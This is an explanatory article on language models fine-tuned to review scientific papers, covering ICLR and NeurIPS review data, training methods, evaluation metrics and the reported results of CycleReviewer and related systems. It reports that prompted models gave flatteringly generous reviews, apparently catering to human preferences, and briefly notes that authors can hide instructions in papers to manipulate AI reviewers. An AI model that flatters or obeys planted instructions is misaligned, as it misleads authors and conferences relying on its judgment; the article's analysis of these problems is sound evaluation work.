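# Fine-tuned AI reviewers of scientific papers: how CycleReviewer, DeepReviewer and similar models were trained, and how far they can be trusted

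## How papers are reviewed and how a language model learns to review

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. The leading venues in machine learning are annual conferences, and most of the evidence about AI reviewers comes from two of them, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). ICLR posts its reviews, ratings and decisions for both accepted and rejected papers on a public website, OpenReview. Developers have used that archive to train language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to review papers.

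A model with this extra training is called a fine-tuned reviewer. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained CycleReviewer on reviews from ICLR 2024. It reads a paper, writes several reviews with ratings, and then writes a verdict as a senior reviewer. In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepReviewer on ICLR material from 2024 and 2025. It can also search earlier literature and check its criticisms against the paper before it gives a verdict.

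Much of the interest in such systems comes from the workload of reviewing. For its 2026 conference, ICLR collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers on 19,525 valid submissions (ICLR, 2026). It accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of the submissions and 39% of the papers that stayed in the process until a decision.

### One paper's path through ICLR

The *CycleResearcher* paper went through this process as a submission to ICLR 2025. It had four reviewers, whom OpenReview identifies only by codes. According to Zhu and colleagues, reviewer 7LzG called the work "highly innovative" but doubted that it would work in other fields, and pointed to the computing power it needed. Reviewer CzSX thought the new datasets would help other researchers. Reviewers GAvj and 5wHA worried about misuse, and 5wHA found the discussion of ethics insufficient.

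Along with the written review, each ICLR reviewer gives an overall rating from 1 to 10, where 5 means just below the bar for acceptance and 6 means just above it. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found from the ratings themselves that reviewers could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 from 2022 to 2025. Reviewers also score the paper from 1 to 4 on soundness (whether the methods and evidence hold up), presentation, and contribution.

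The authors then reply and may revise the paper during the discussion, and reviewers can change their ratings in response. Weng and colleagues, for example, thank their reviewers for helping them complete a fuller checklist of ethical considerations. OpenReview overwrites a reviewer's earlier rating with the final one, so the public record usually holds the reviewer's opinion after discussion rather than their first reaction to the paper. This is one of several flaws in reviews as training data.

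An area chair, a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, reads all this and writes the meta-review, which summarizes the reviews and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. ICLR asks senior area chairs to keep standards consistent across area chairs and to settle the most difficult cases with the program chairs, who run the whole selection. The example paper, *CycleResearcher*, received four ratings that averaged close to 6, and the conference accepted it as a poster.

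In its guide for 2026 reviewers, ICLR says that a review should establish whether a paper "will bring sufficient value to the community and contribute new knowledge". It asks reviewers to consider what problem the paper tackles, whether it is well placed in the existing literature, whether the results are correct and support the claims, and how much the work matters. They should also help the authors improve the paper, whether or not it is accepted. Reviewers must therefore use one review to point out errors, judge novelty, advise the authors and help the conference decide whether to accept the paper.

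A rating captures only part of a review. ICLR's guide includes two sample reviews as examples for new reviewers. One recommends rejection and ends with fourteen suggestions that the reviewer says did not affect the score. The other leans towards acceptance, even though the reviewer could not verify a step in a proof and suspected that one of the theorems had already appeared elsewhere. Someone who saw only the ratings would not know about the unverified step. The lowest rating on a scale can also be ambiguous. At NeurIPS in 2021, a 1 meant "Trivial or wrong", which are very different complaints.

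### How far human reviewers disagree

Developers test AI reviewers mostly against human ratings and decisions, so it matters how consistent those are. NeurIPS has measured this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions, chosen at random, to two independent committees.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs in 2014. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43. One committee accepted 43 papers in total and the other 44, so a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

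By 2021, the conference had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment that year with 882 papers, which produced nearly the same results.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
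| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

In 2021 each committee accepted about 22.7% of its papers. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. The real committees disagreed on 23.0%, which is closer to the random rate than to full agreement. That figure slightly understates their disagreement because it includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews, on which the committees had no chance to disagree. Without those papers, Huang puts the figure at 26.6%.

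Many of the papers on which the two committees disagreed were borderline. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about the disagreements. In 48% of the answers, the area chair thought the paper could have gone either way, and in only 7% that the other committee had been right. In some cases, though, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

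Cortes and Lawrence also tried to separate the sources of the variation. They modeled the rating that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

where *f* is the part of the judgment that all reviewers of the paper share, *b* is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and *ε* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that particular paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the correction for harshness is made, then, roughly half of the variation in ratings is personal opinion.

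This limits how well any reviewer, human or machine, can match a set of human scores. From the 2021 correlation, Huang calculates that the ratings of two individual reviewers would correlate at only about 0.26 to 0.32. If the two committees' errors are independent, even a perfect judge of what their scores have in common would correlate with one committee's average at about 0.77, the square root of 0.586. ICLR has never run a two-committee experiment, but Huang estimates statistically that new reviewers would change 20% to 25% of its decisions from 2017 to 2025. That estimate may be too low, because the same method, with four reviewers per paper, gave less disagreement than NeurIPS observed in 2021.

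Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly but choose badly. Seven years after the 2014 reviews, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citations. They found no significant correlation between citations and reviewers' scores among the accepted papers, but did find one among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. Citations are a crude measure of worth, but this pattern suggests that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. Some disagreement is also useful. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that having several reviewers is valuable because they notice different things.

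### Training a model on reviews

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example outputs and adjust its parameters to make those outputs more likely.

Take one paper and one human review of it. The model receives the paper, then the review one token at a time, and at each point it has to predict the next token the reviewer wrote. For a paper *x* and a review of *T* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*<sub>T</sub>, training reduces the quantity

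$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the reviewer wrote "The experiments lack a baseline" and the model gave "lack" a probability of 0.2 after the first two words. That token adds 1.61 to the total (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds 0.69. Developers train the model this way on thousands of reviews. The trained model writes its review of a new paper, including the scores, one token at a time.

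If the human rating was 6 and the model gave "6" a probability of 0.3, the penalty is 1.20 whether the most likely other rating was 5 or 10, so guessing close to the human rating doesn't reduce it. The formula also treats a reviewer's mistaken criticism as a correct answer, so training moves the model towards it just as it would towards a sound one.

The cheaper alternative is a prompted reviewer, a general-purpose model that is given instructions, and perhaps the conference's review form and a sample review, without any change to its parameters. In their survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that researchers moved to fine-tuning because prompted models gave generic, overly positive reviews and strayed from the required format. The studies they cite for this are from 2023 and 2024, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since.

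Reinforcement learning doesn't require example reviews for the model to copy. The model writes several reviews, each review receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose human reviewers give a paper an average rating of 5.5, and the model writes three reviews that rate it 4, 6 and 8. If the reward is based on closeness to the human average, the review that gives a 6 scores highest, and the model becomes more likely to write reviews like it. Developers must decide what to reward, and a reward based only on the rating would not measure the quality of the criticisms.

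The score often comes from a second model, called the reward model. Weng and colleagues built CycleReviewer for this role, first training it on human reviews by supervised fine-tuning. They then had a paper-writing model, CycleResearcher, produce three versions of a paper at a time, and used CycleReviewer's average rating to pick the best and the worst. They trained CycleResearcher further to write more like the best version and less like the worst. Any quirk in CycleReviewer's ratings could therefore affect the papers CycleResearcher learned to write.

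### Measuring an AI reviewer

The most common test compares a model's rating of each paper with the average human rating. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the two, ignoring sign. Mean squared error (MSE) squares each difference before averaging, so large errors count more. For example, errors of 1 and 1 on two papers give an MAE and an MSE of 1, while errors of 0 and 2 give the same MAE but an MSE of 2.

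Neither measure shows whether the model can tell better papers from worse ones. For that, researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the papers in the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The measures can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| | Human average | Model A | Model B |
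|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 3 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Paper 2 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Paper 3 | 6 | 5.4 | 8 |
| Paper 4 | 8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| MAE | | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| MSE | | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Rank correlation | | −1 | 1 |

Model A has the smaller error on both measures because its scores stay near the middle of the scale, but it ranks the papers in exactly the reverse order. A conference that had to choose two papers would want Model B, which scores every paper two points too high but ranks them perfectly.

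Weng and colleagues also need a comparable error measure for human reviewers. Nobody can observe a paper's true quality, so they compare one reviewer's rating with the average of the others. With ratings of 3, 6, 6 and 8, the reviewer who gave the 8 is 3 points from the others' average of 5. Accuracy on the accept-or-reject decision also needs careful interpretation. ICLR rejected 61% of the 2026 papers that reached a decision, so a program that rejected every paper would have been right 61% of the time.

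Checking the scores doesn't test the written review, so many researchers evaluate it with an LLM judge, a language model that grades a review or decides which of two is better. Zhu and colleagues gave their judge the paper and two reviews in random order, and had it return a win, a loss or a tie on qualities such as analytical depth and technical accuracy. If a system gets 70 wins, 20 losses and 10 ties in 100 comparisons, its win rate is 70%. A high win rate shows that the judge usually preferred the system's reviews, but the criticisms in them may still be wrong.

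How far to trust a fine-tuned reviewer depends on four questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether its scores match human scores. Score error and rank correlation can measure this, within the limits set by human disagreement, but a model could do fairly well by rating every paper near the average, without finding a single mistake. The second is whether it finds errors, which researchers can test more directly by putting a known mistake into a paper and checking whether the review reports it (an injected-error test). The third is whether it resists manipulation, since authors can hide instructions in a paper or polish the prose to get a better review. The fourth is whether its comments help authors write better papers.

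## Public reviews as training data and the first models built on them, 2018–2024

Until 2018, hardly anyone except journal editors and conference chairs could study peer reviews in large numbers. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first public research dataset of peer reviews, with 10,770 reviews of about 3,000 papers. The team asked authors and reviewers at two computational linguistics conferences to donate their papers and reviews, and received 314 reviews. They downloaded the other 10,456 from public websites where NeurIPS and ICLR had posted them.

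Later developers relied mostly on the same two conferences, and the number of available reviews grew quickly. The dataset in *Peer Review as A Multi-Turn and Long-Context Dialogue with Role-Based Interactions* (Tan, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) has 1,474 reviews from ICLR 2017 and 22,282 from ICLR 2024.

The first models trained on PeerRead predicted whether a conference would accept a paper, but didn't write reviews. They were simple classifiers, built by Kang and colleagues, that used features such as the length of the title, the number of equations and the presence of an appendix. On ICLR 2017 papers, the best one was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for rejecting every paper. Removing the appendix feature alone lowered its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. None of these features shows whether the research is sound, so a program can predict decisions better than a trivial guess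 without judging the science.

Kang and colleagues also compared reviewers' overall recommendations at ACL 2017 with their scores for particular qualities. The recommendations had a correlation of 0.59 with "substance" (the amount of work in the paper), 0.42 with clarity and 0.01 with soundness. The sample was only 275 donated reviews, but if the pattern is general, a model could learn to reproduce recommendations without learning much about whether papers are correct.

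### The 2021 attempt to automate reviewing

Yuan, Liu and Neubig (2021), in *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?*, trained a model to write whole reviews. They collected 28,119 reviews of 8,877 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. In 1,000 of these reviews, six students marked the passages that discussed qualities such as originality or clarity and labeled each one as praise or criticism. A classifier trained on those labels marked the remaining reviews.

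The base model was BART, an earlier language model that could take in only 1,024 tokens, while the papers averaged about 6,800 words. A program therefore first picked out sentences likely to matter, such as those with words like "propose", and BART then wrote a review from them. In some versions, BART also learned to predict which quality of the paper each part of its review discussed.

Human judges compared the generated reviews with real ones for 28 papers. The best version of the system summarized papers about as accurately as human reviewers did (93% against 91%), but the judges accepted at most 44% of the evidence that the generated reviews gave for their criticisms, compared with 76% for human reviewers. Yuan and colleagues also scored each review's recommendation 1 if it agreed with the conference's decision, −1 if it contradicted the decision, and 0 if it was neutral. Human reviews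 averaged 0.30. The six versions of the system averaged between −0.12 and −0.38, so their recommendations contradicted the decision more often than they agreed with it.

The sentence "The paper is well-written and easy to follow" appeared in more than 90% of the generated reviews, but in the reviews of just over 10% of papers in the training data. The system searched for the most likely text, which probably explains the increase. A stock sentence that fits any paper can be more likely than any one specific remark, even if most reviewers never write it. The generated reviews also contained fewer questions, averaging 0.32 compared with 2.04 in human reviews.

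Yuan and colleagues also checked for bias by comparing papers with and without an author who seemed to be a native English speaker, a crude test based on names and institutions. Compared with human reviewers, the system showed a smaller gap between the two groups on clarity but was harsher on the originality of papers by non-native speakers. They concluded that scientific reviewing could not yet be automated.

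### New training targets in 2024

By 2024, developers could start from open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters that could read a full paper. Generic reviews remained a problem, and more training could make it worse. In an example from *Reviewer2* (Gao, Brantley and Joachims, 2024), a model wrote after 500 training steps that the paper "proposes a simple and efficient differentiable data generation pipeline". After 2,000 steps, it wrote, "The paper is well-written and straightforward. The method is technically sound."

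Gao and colleagues attribute the models' general remarks to the way the task is set up. Three reviewers of one paper may each raise a different specific problem, while all of them comment on the writing and the experiments. If the input doesn't specify which reviewer to imitate, general remarks are the safest prediction because they resemble all three reviews.

Reviewer2 therefore uses two models, both built on Llama-2-7B. The first takes the paper and generates an "aspect prompt", a short set of questions for a review to address. The second takes the paper and the prompt, and generates the review. Existing datasets had no such prompts, so the larger Llama-2-70B was used to generate, from each human review, the questions that the review seemed to answer. The same model then scored each prompt from 1 to 5 and generated a new one if the score was below 5, for up to five attempts. This gave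 Gao and colleagues prompts for almost all of the 99,727 reviews in their dataset, which covers 27,805 papers.

A review's specificity score was its similarity in wording and meaning to human reviews of the same paper, minus its similarity to reviews of other papers. A review that would suit any paper scores near zero. Specificity rose during training with aspect prompts and fell without them. The two-model system also came closer than the one-model version to the best-matching human review of each paper, although its average similarity to all of the reviews was about the same. It had learned to write like one reviewer at a time, but these similarity scores don't measure whether that reviewer was right.

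Yu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Peer Reviewing in Paper SEA*, took nearly the opposite approach and merged each paper's reviews into one. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to merge the reviews for a fifth of the training papers, then trained a smaller model, Mistral-7B, on those examples to merge the rest. They trained a second Mistral-7B to write the merged reviews from the papers, which came from NeurIPS 2023 and ICLR 2024.

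A third model estimated how far each generated review was from a balanced view of the paper. It learned this from the difference between each human reviewer's rating and the paper's average, weighted by the reviewers' stated confidence. If the estimate was too high, the system wrote the review again, up to ten times.

The full version of SEA, which was trained on merged reviews, wrote reviews that overlapped more with the human ones than did those from a model trained on one randomly chosen review per paper. But each output was compared with all of a paper's human reviews joined together, which favors longer output, and on ICLR 2024 SEA averaged 852 tokens per review while the single-review model averaged 380. SEA also predicted ratings more accurately, with a mean squared error of 1.72 compared with 2.12. Its accept-or-reject decisions were right for 58.2% of the papers, but rejecting every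 paper would have been right for about 63%, because ICLR accepted only about 37%.

SEA's idea of balance can also count against a reviewer who is right. Yu and colleagues give the example of a paper rated 2, 6, 6 and 6, and treat the review with the 2 as lower in quality because it is far from the average. That reviewer may have misread the paper, or may be the only one who found a fatal mistake.

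Tan and colleagues wanted models to learn the discussion as well as the first review. Their dataset, ReviewMT, contains 92,017 reviews of 26,841 papers from ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications*. It arranges the ICLR reviews as conversations in which reviewers comment, authors reply, reviewers give final comments and scores, and a decision maker accepts or rejects the paper.

Seven open-weight models were fine-tuned and tested on 100 papers from ICLR 2024. Most of the measurable gain was in following the review form. Before fine-tuning, no model included a score in more than about 19% of its final reviews. Afterwards, the share ranged from 20% to 100%, and the scores given had a mean absolute error of about 1. Every fine-tuned model still gave a clear decision on fewer than half of the papers, and Baichuan2, which had the best results on decisions, gave a clear decision on only 14%.

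### OpenReviewer

*OpenReviewer* (Idahl and Ahmadi, 2024) used a simpler method but selected its training data more carefully. Idahl and Ahmadi wanted to give authors critical feedback before submission, and say the system shouldn't replace human reviewers. They started with 141,000 reviews of 36,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS from 2022 onwards. After dropping the longest and shortest 1% of papers and reviews, they kept only reviews whose reviewers had rated themselves roughly "confident, but not absolutely certain" or higher, which left about 79,000 reviews.

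The researchers used a program to convert each PDF into plain text with its equations and tables, and removed the appendices. Each training example began with instructions based on ICLR's 2024 reviewer guide and a template listing the sections and rating scales on that conference's form. The paper came next, and the model had to produce the human review of it. Because the template is part of the input, one model can learn from conferences with different forms, and a user can edit the template to get different sections in the review.

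The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Idahl and Ahmadi trained all of its parameters in three passes through the data, which took 34 hours on 64 graphics processors.

Idahl and Ahmadi tested the model on 400 papers from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025 that it hadn't trained on. They gave four prompted reviewers the same instructions and templates. Each system wrote one review per paper, and the researchers converted all overall ratings to a 1-to-10 scale.

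| | Average rating | Average distance from the human average | Rating matches at least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 2.95 | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.9 | 3.03 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 | 2.77 | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 2.34 | 23.8% |
| OpenReviewer | 5.4 | 0.96 | 55.5% |
| Human reviewers | 5.4 | | |

OpenReviewer is the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra training, so the comparison between these two is the most informative. The training lowered the model's average rating by 2.7 points, to the level of human reviewers. Without that training, a Llama model almost nine times as large did no better than the small one. All of these models date from 2024, so the figures don't show how generous current prompted reviewers are.

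### Why prompted reviewers were generous, and what imitation corrected

Yu and colleagues saw the same generosity in Mistral-7B. Without fine-tuning, it accepted almost every ICLR 2024 paper on which it gave a usable decision, and they suggest that it was catering to human preferences. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of the chatbots' answers, and people tend to like encouragement. The guidelines that Idahl and Ahmadi gave every model may also have raised scores, because they include the words "Be positive and constructive". An experienced reviewer would be unlikely to read that as a request for high scores, but a model might.

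Prompting alone also gives a model no information about how reviewers at a conference use the rating scale, such as how rarely they give an 8. Fine-tuning supplies that information through thousands of examples. If a model initially gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.1, but human reviewers usually write 5, training moves probability from 8 to 5. The written criticism changes in the same way, as the model learns how often reviewers complain and what they complain about.

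Much of the improvement in OpenReviewer's ratings could come from learning the usual scores rather than from judging individual papers better. Its average error was 0.96 points, compared with 2.34 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's ratings were on average 2.3 points too high, so nearly all of its error was overrating. If errors follow a bell curve, the published averages and spreads imply that subtracting 2.3 from every GPT-4o rating would have cut its average error to about 1.0. Giving every paper a 5.4 would have done about as well, if the spread of 1.2 points that Idahl and Ahmadi report for human ratings refers to the papers' average ratings. Idahl and Ahmadi did not report a rank correlation, so it is unclear how well OpenReviewer's ratings order the papers.

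Their other test compared whole reviews. GPT-4o read a paper's human reviews and judged which of two generated reviews was closer to them. OpenReviewer won 60% of the comparisons with GPT-4o's reviews and 76% of those with the larger Llama's. The judge had to consider the numerical ratings as well as the text, so OpenReviewer may again have won some comparisons by giving the usual scores. Idahl and Ahmadi acknowledge that similarity to human reviews may not always mean quality. The test also did not measure whether OpenReviewer finds real mistakes. Outside researchers examined that in 2026 by inserting errors into papers.

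### What is missing from the archive, and what shouldn't be in it

Most of these systems learned from the same narrow set of conferences.

| Dataset or system | Reviews | Main sources | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeerRead (2018) | 10,770 | NeurIPS, ICLR | simple classifiers |
| Yuan and colleagues (2021) | 28,119 | NeurIPS, ICLR | BART |
| Reviewer2 (2024) | 99,727 | ICLR, NeurIPS | Llama-2-7B |
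| SEA (2024) | about 37,000, with a tenth of the data held out for testing | ICLR 2024, NeurIPS 2023 | Mistral-7B |
| ReviewMT (2024) | 92,017 | ICLR, *Nature Communications* | seven open-weight models |
| OpenReviewer (2024) | about 79,000 after filtering | ICLR, NeurIPS | Llama-3.1-8B |

Review-5k and DeepReview-13K, the datasets behind CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer, also come from ICLR. A model trained on them learns what machine learning researchers expect, such as comparisons on standard tests, and its reviews may call for the same things in papers where they make no sense. Gao et al. and Yu et al. tested their systems on other conferences, but only in the neighboring field of computational linguistics.

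The archive is also short of rejected papers. For years, NeurIPS published reviews only for papers it accepted. All the NeurIPS papers in the 2021 dataset were accepted, as were 95% of those that Yu and colleagues collected from NeurIPS 2023. A model can therefore learn to predict acceptance from the NeurIPS format alone. SEA's decisions on NeurIPS 2023 papers were 99.7% correct, but accepting every paper would have been correct about 95% of the time.

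Reviewers often contradict one another, but training treats every review as correct. If a paper has ratings of 3, 6, 6 and 8, the model's loss is lowest when it assigns a probability of 25% to 3, 50% to 6 and 25% to 8. The average loss is then still 1.04, and more training on that paper can't reduce it. The same problem occurs with review text when one reviewer calls an idea novel and another calls it incremental. OpenReviewer's filter for confident reviewers doesn't solve this, because two confident reviewers can disagree.

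AI-written reviews are a newer problem. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so reviewers for NeurIPS 2023 and later conferences could ask a chatbot to write some or all of a review. ReviewMT, SEA and OpenReviewer all use reviews from that period. OpenReviewer's filters for length and confidence wouldn't remove such text, since a reviewer can paste in a chatbot's review and still report high confidence. If those reviews are vague or too generous, the model learns the habits that fine-tuning is supposed to correct. AI-written reviews in the test data can also make a system seem closer to human reviewers when it is really closer to a chatbot. SEA used AI text deliberately, training its model on merged reviews that another language model had written.

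Preparing the papers for training can also remove material that the reviews discuss. Idahl and Ahmadi removed the appendices, which human reviewers could read. If a reviewer criticizes a proof in the appendix, the model has to predict that criticism without the proof. Tan and colleagues left out the figures, which creates the same problem for comments on a graph.

### Reviews of papers that have since changed

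ICLR authors may revise their papers during the discussion and again after acceptance, so a developer who downloads the latest PDF may pair a review of the original version with a revised one. Idahl and Ahmadi point out that the final version usually takes the reviews into account, so some of the criticisms no longer apply.

Suppose a reviewer writes "The experiments lack a baseline", meaning a comparison with an existing method. The authors add one, and the developer downloads the revised paper. The model is then trained to predict that complaint from a paper that has a baseline. One such pair does little harm, but many can have a large effect. For example, suppose 100 of 200 papers originally lack a baseline. Reviewers complain about 60 of them, and authors fix the problem in 40 of those. Reviewers also wrongly complain about 5 of the 100 papers that had a baseline from the start.

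| | With the original papers | With the revised papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers without a baseline | 100 | 60 |
| Complaints about them | 60 (60%) | 20 (33%) |
| Papers with a baseline | 100 | 140 |
| Complaints about them | 5 (5%) | 45 (32%) |

A model trained on the original papers can learn that the complaint depends on what is in the paper. With the revised papers, the complaint is about equally common whether or not there is a baseline, so the best the model can do is make it about a third of the time, regardless of what the paper contains. The more faults authors fix in revision, the weaker the link between the criticism and the paper.

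The ratings have a similar problem. A reviewer may have raised the final rating on OpenReview after the revision but left the criticisms from the first reading unchanged. A model trained on "The experiments lack a baseline" followed by an 8 may learn that serious criticism needn't affect the score.

Idahl and Ahmadi downloaded the earliest available version of each paper. For some conferences the original anonymous submission was no longer available, so they used a version with the authors' names, which could let the model link ratings to well-known people or institutions. A final rating may also reflect later changes that the model never sees. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) dealt with both problems by matching each initial submission with its reviews and initial scores. Its dataset has 5,011 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, far fewer than the 36,000 that Idahl and Ahmadi started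 with.

### Licenses and consent

Reviewers who write for a public website know that others will read their reviews, but they haven't thereby agreed to help train a model. PeerRead included a donated paper only if its author and at least one reviewer had opted in, but Kang and colleagues collected reviews from public websites without asking anyone individually. They also warn that parts of the dataset may have different licenses, so permission to use one part doesn't necessarily cover another.

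Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2022) argued in *NLPeer* that a lack of clearly licensed datasets was holding back research on peer review. They released what they call the first ethically sourced collection from several fields, with more than 11,000 reviews of over 5,000 papers. It includes drafts and final versions of papers, which also helps with the problem of revised papers. Gao and colleagues state that all the data in Reviewer2 was either collected with explicit consent or openly licensed, and that they removed reviewers' personal information. Tan and colleagues say that they followed the *Nature Communications* website's rules for automated downloading. Such rules cover which pages a program may visit, not whether the reviewers agreed to this use.

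Asking for consent also changes which reviews a dataset contains. The donated ACL reviews in PeerRead averaged 531 words, compared with 346 for the ICLR reviews, all of which Kang and colleagues had collected. They suspect the donated reviews are better than average because reviewers chose whether to share them.

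## CycleReviewer, 2024: its training and its claim to beat human reviewers

CycleReviewer was trained on fewer papers than OpenReviewer, all from one year of one conference. Weng and colleagues built it to judge drafts by their paper-writing model, CycleResearcher, and also tested it as a reviewer in its own right. In their 2024 preprint, they reported that it predicted papers' scores with 26.89% less error than individual human reviewers, and took this as a sign that language models "can surpass expert-level performance". The percentage doesn't match their own results table, although CycleReviewer also comes out ahead there. More seriously, the test is so easy that a program that gave every paper the same rating would probably have beaten the human reviewers too.

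### The Review-5k dataset

For their training dataset, Review-5k, Weng and colleagues collected each paper's title, abstract, PDF and reviews from ICLR 2024's pages on OpenReview. They used the paper's LaTeX source, which preserves equations and tables, if they could find it on the preprint server arXiv. Otherwise, they converted the PDF to text with a program called MagicDoc. Each review has a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors, and scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and the paper overall.

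The published version of Weng and colleagues' paper reports 4,991 papers and more than 16,000 reviews, with 4,189 papers for training and 782 for testing, but those two parts add up to only 4,971. The preprint reports 4,970 papers, with 781 for testing, which does add up, so the published total may be a slip. The difference is too small to affect the results.

Review-5k covers about two thirds of the 7,304 ICLR 2024 submissions listed in Paper Copilot's *ICLR Statistics*, a web page that compiles figures from OpenReview. The test papers had an average rating of 5.53, compared with 5.11 for all submissions. Review-5k probably contains few withdrawn papers, which averaged only 4.02.

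Some of the arXiv files are probably revised versions that no longer match the reviewers' criticisms, a problem that Idahl and Ahmadi had tried to avoid.

### Training

CycleReviewer started as Mistral-Large-2, an open-weight model with 123 billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI. That is about fifteen times the size of OpenReviewer. Adjusting every parameter of such a large model takes a great deal of computer memory, so Weng and colleagues used LoRA-GA, a variant of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). With LoRA, developers leave an original table of weights *W* unchanged and learn a correction to it, which is the product of two narrow tables:

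$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. *B* might have 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and *A* 16 rows and 10,000 columns, which leaves only 320,000 numbers to train. LoRA-GA chooses the starting values of *A* and *B* so that the first training steps change the model in nearly the same way as adjusting all the weights would.

Weng and colleagues made 12 passes through the training papers in batches of 32, for a total of roughly 1,570 updates. Idahl and Ahmadi made three passes through a much larger set. After 12 passes a model may have memorized parts of particular reviews, so only its results on papers outside the training set are informative.

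Weng and colleagues kept the test papers out of the training set, but they came from the same conference and year as the training papers. A good result therefore shows that the model learned the habits of ICLR 2024 reviewers, and the next year's reviewers may differ. The base model may also have seen some of the test papers already. Weng and colleagues give CycleReviewer's knowledge cutoff as January 2024, and the submissions were public on OpenReview by then.

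### A simulated panel of reviewers

CycleReviewer writes a whole panel's reviews together, unlike OpenReviewer, which writes one review at a time. Zhu's description page for the *Review-5K* dataset gives an example record for an accepted paper on merging models, with ratings of 6, 5, 6 and 6. The input is an instruction to act as an expert academic reviewer, followed by the paper's title and text. The model must learn to output all of the reviews and the decision as one long text.

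Weng and colleagues order the reviews from harshest to kindest, so the example's ratings would be 5, 6, 6 and 6. A simulated senior reviewer then summarizes the paper, explains why the score isn't higher and why it isn't lower, and decides whether to accept or reject the paper. The system's final score is the average of the simulated ratings, which would be 5.75 here.

Weng and colleagues say they use this order to present a range of views, from critical to favorable, before the senior reviewer's assessment. The order also makes it easier to train on reviewers who disagree. If a paper's ratings always come in the order 3, 6, 6, 8, the model learns only one sequence for that paper, instead of four separate reviews that each count as the right answer. The model can also write one hostile review and one friendly one, without having to find remarks that suit both.

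But the simulated reviewers aren't independent. CycleReviewer generates each review with the earlier ones as input, whereas an ICLR reviewer writes a first review without seeing the others. The same complaint from three simulated reviewers is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be from three people. Some of the disagreement among them also comes from the format of the training data, in which the first reviewer is always the harshest, so the model learns to start with a low rating even for good papers. When Weng and colleagues ran it on accepted conference papers, the lowest rating in each panel averaged 3.91 and the highest 6.98.

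### The reported results

Weng and colleagues compared CycleReviewer with one human reviewer per paper and with six prompted reviewers. The prompted models followed the review procedure from the AI Scientist, an earlier system in which general-purpose models write and review papers. Each model is given a sample review, revises its own review over five rounds, and combines five such reviews into one. The errors below are distances from the average rating given by the paper's other human reviewers.

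| | MSE | MAE | Correct decisions | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 2.34 | 1.16 | 75.40% | 75.39 |
| CycleReviewer | 1.43 | 0.92 | 74.24% | 73.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.02 | 1.34 | 50.98% | 50.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.44 | 1.53 | 53.06% | 34.72 |
| GLM-4 | 4.45 | 1.81 | 49.49% | 33.10 |
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 4.62 | 1.83 | 45.11% | 39.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.40 | 2.23 | 48.05% | 32.44 |
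| GPT-4o | 6.61 | 2.24 | 52.58% | 34.51 |

Macro F1 measures accuracy, giving accepted and rejected papers equal weight. A program that gives every paper the same verdict, and is right half the time, scores 33. Four of the prompted models scored close to that, so they must have given nearly all papers the same verdict. It was probably "accept", since such models rated papers generously in other tests from that year.

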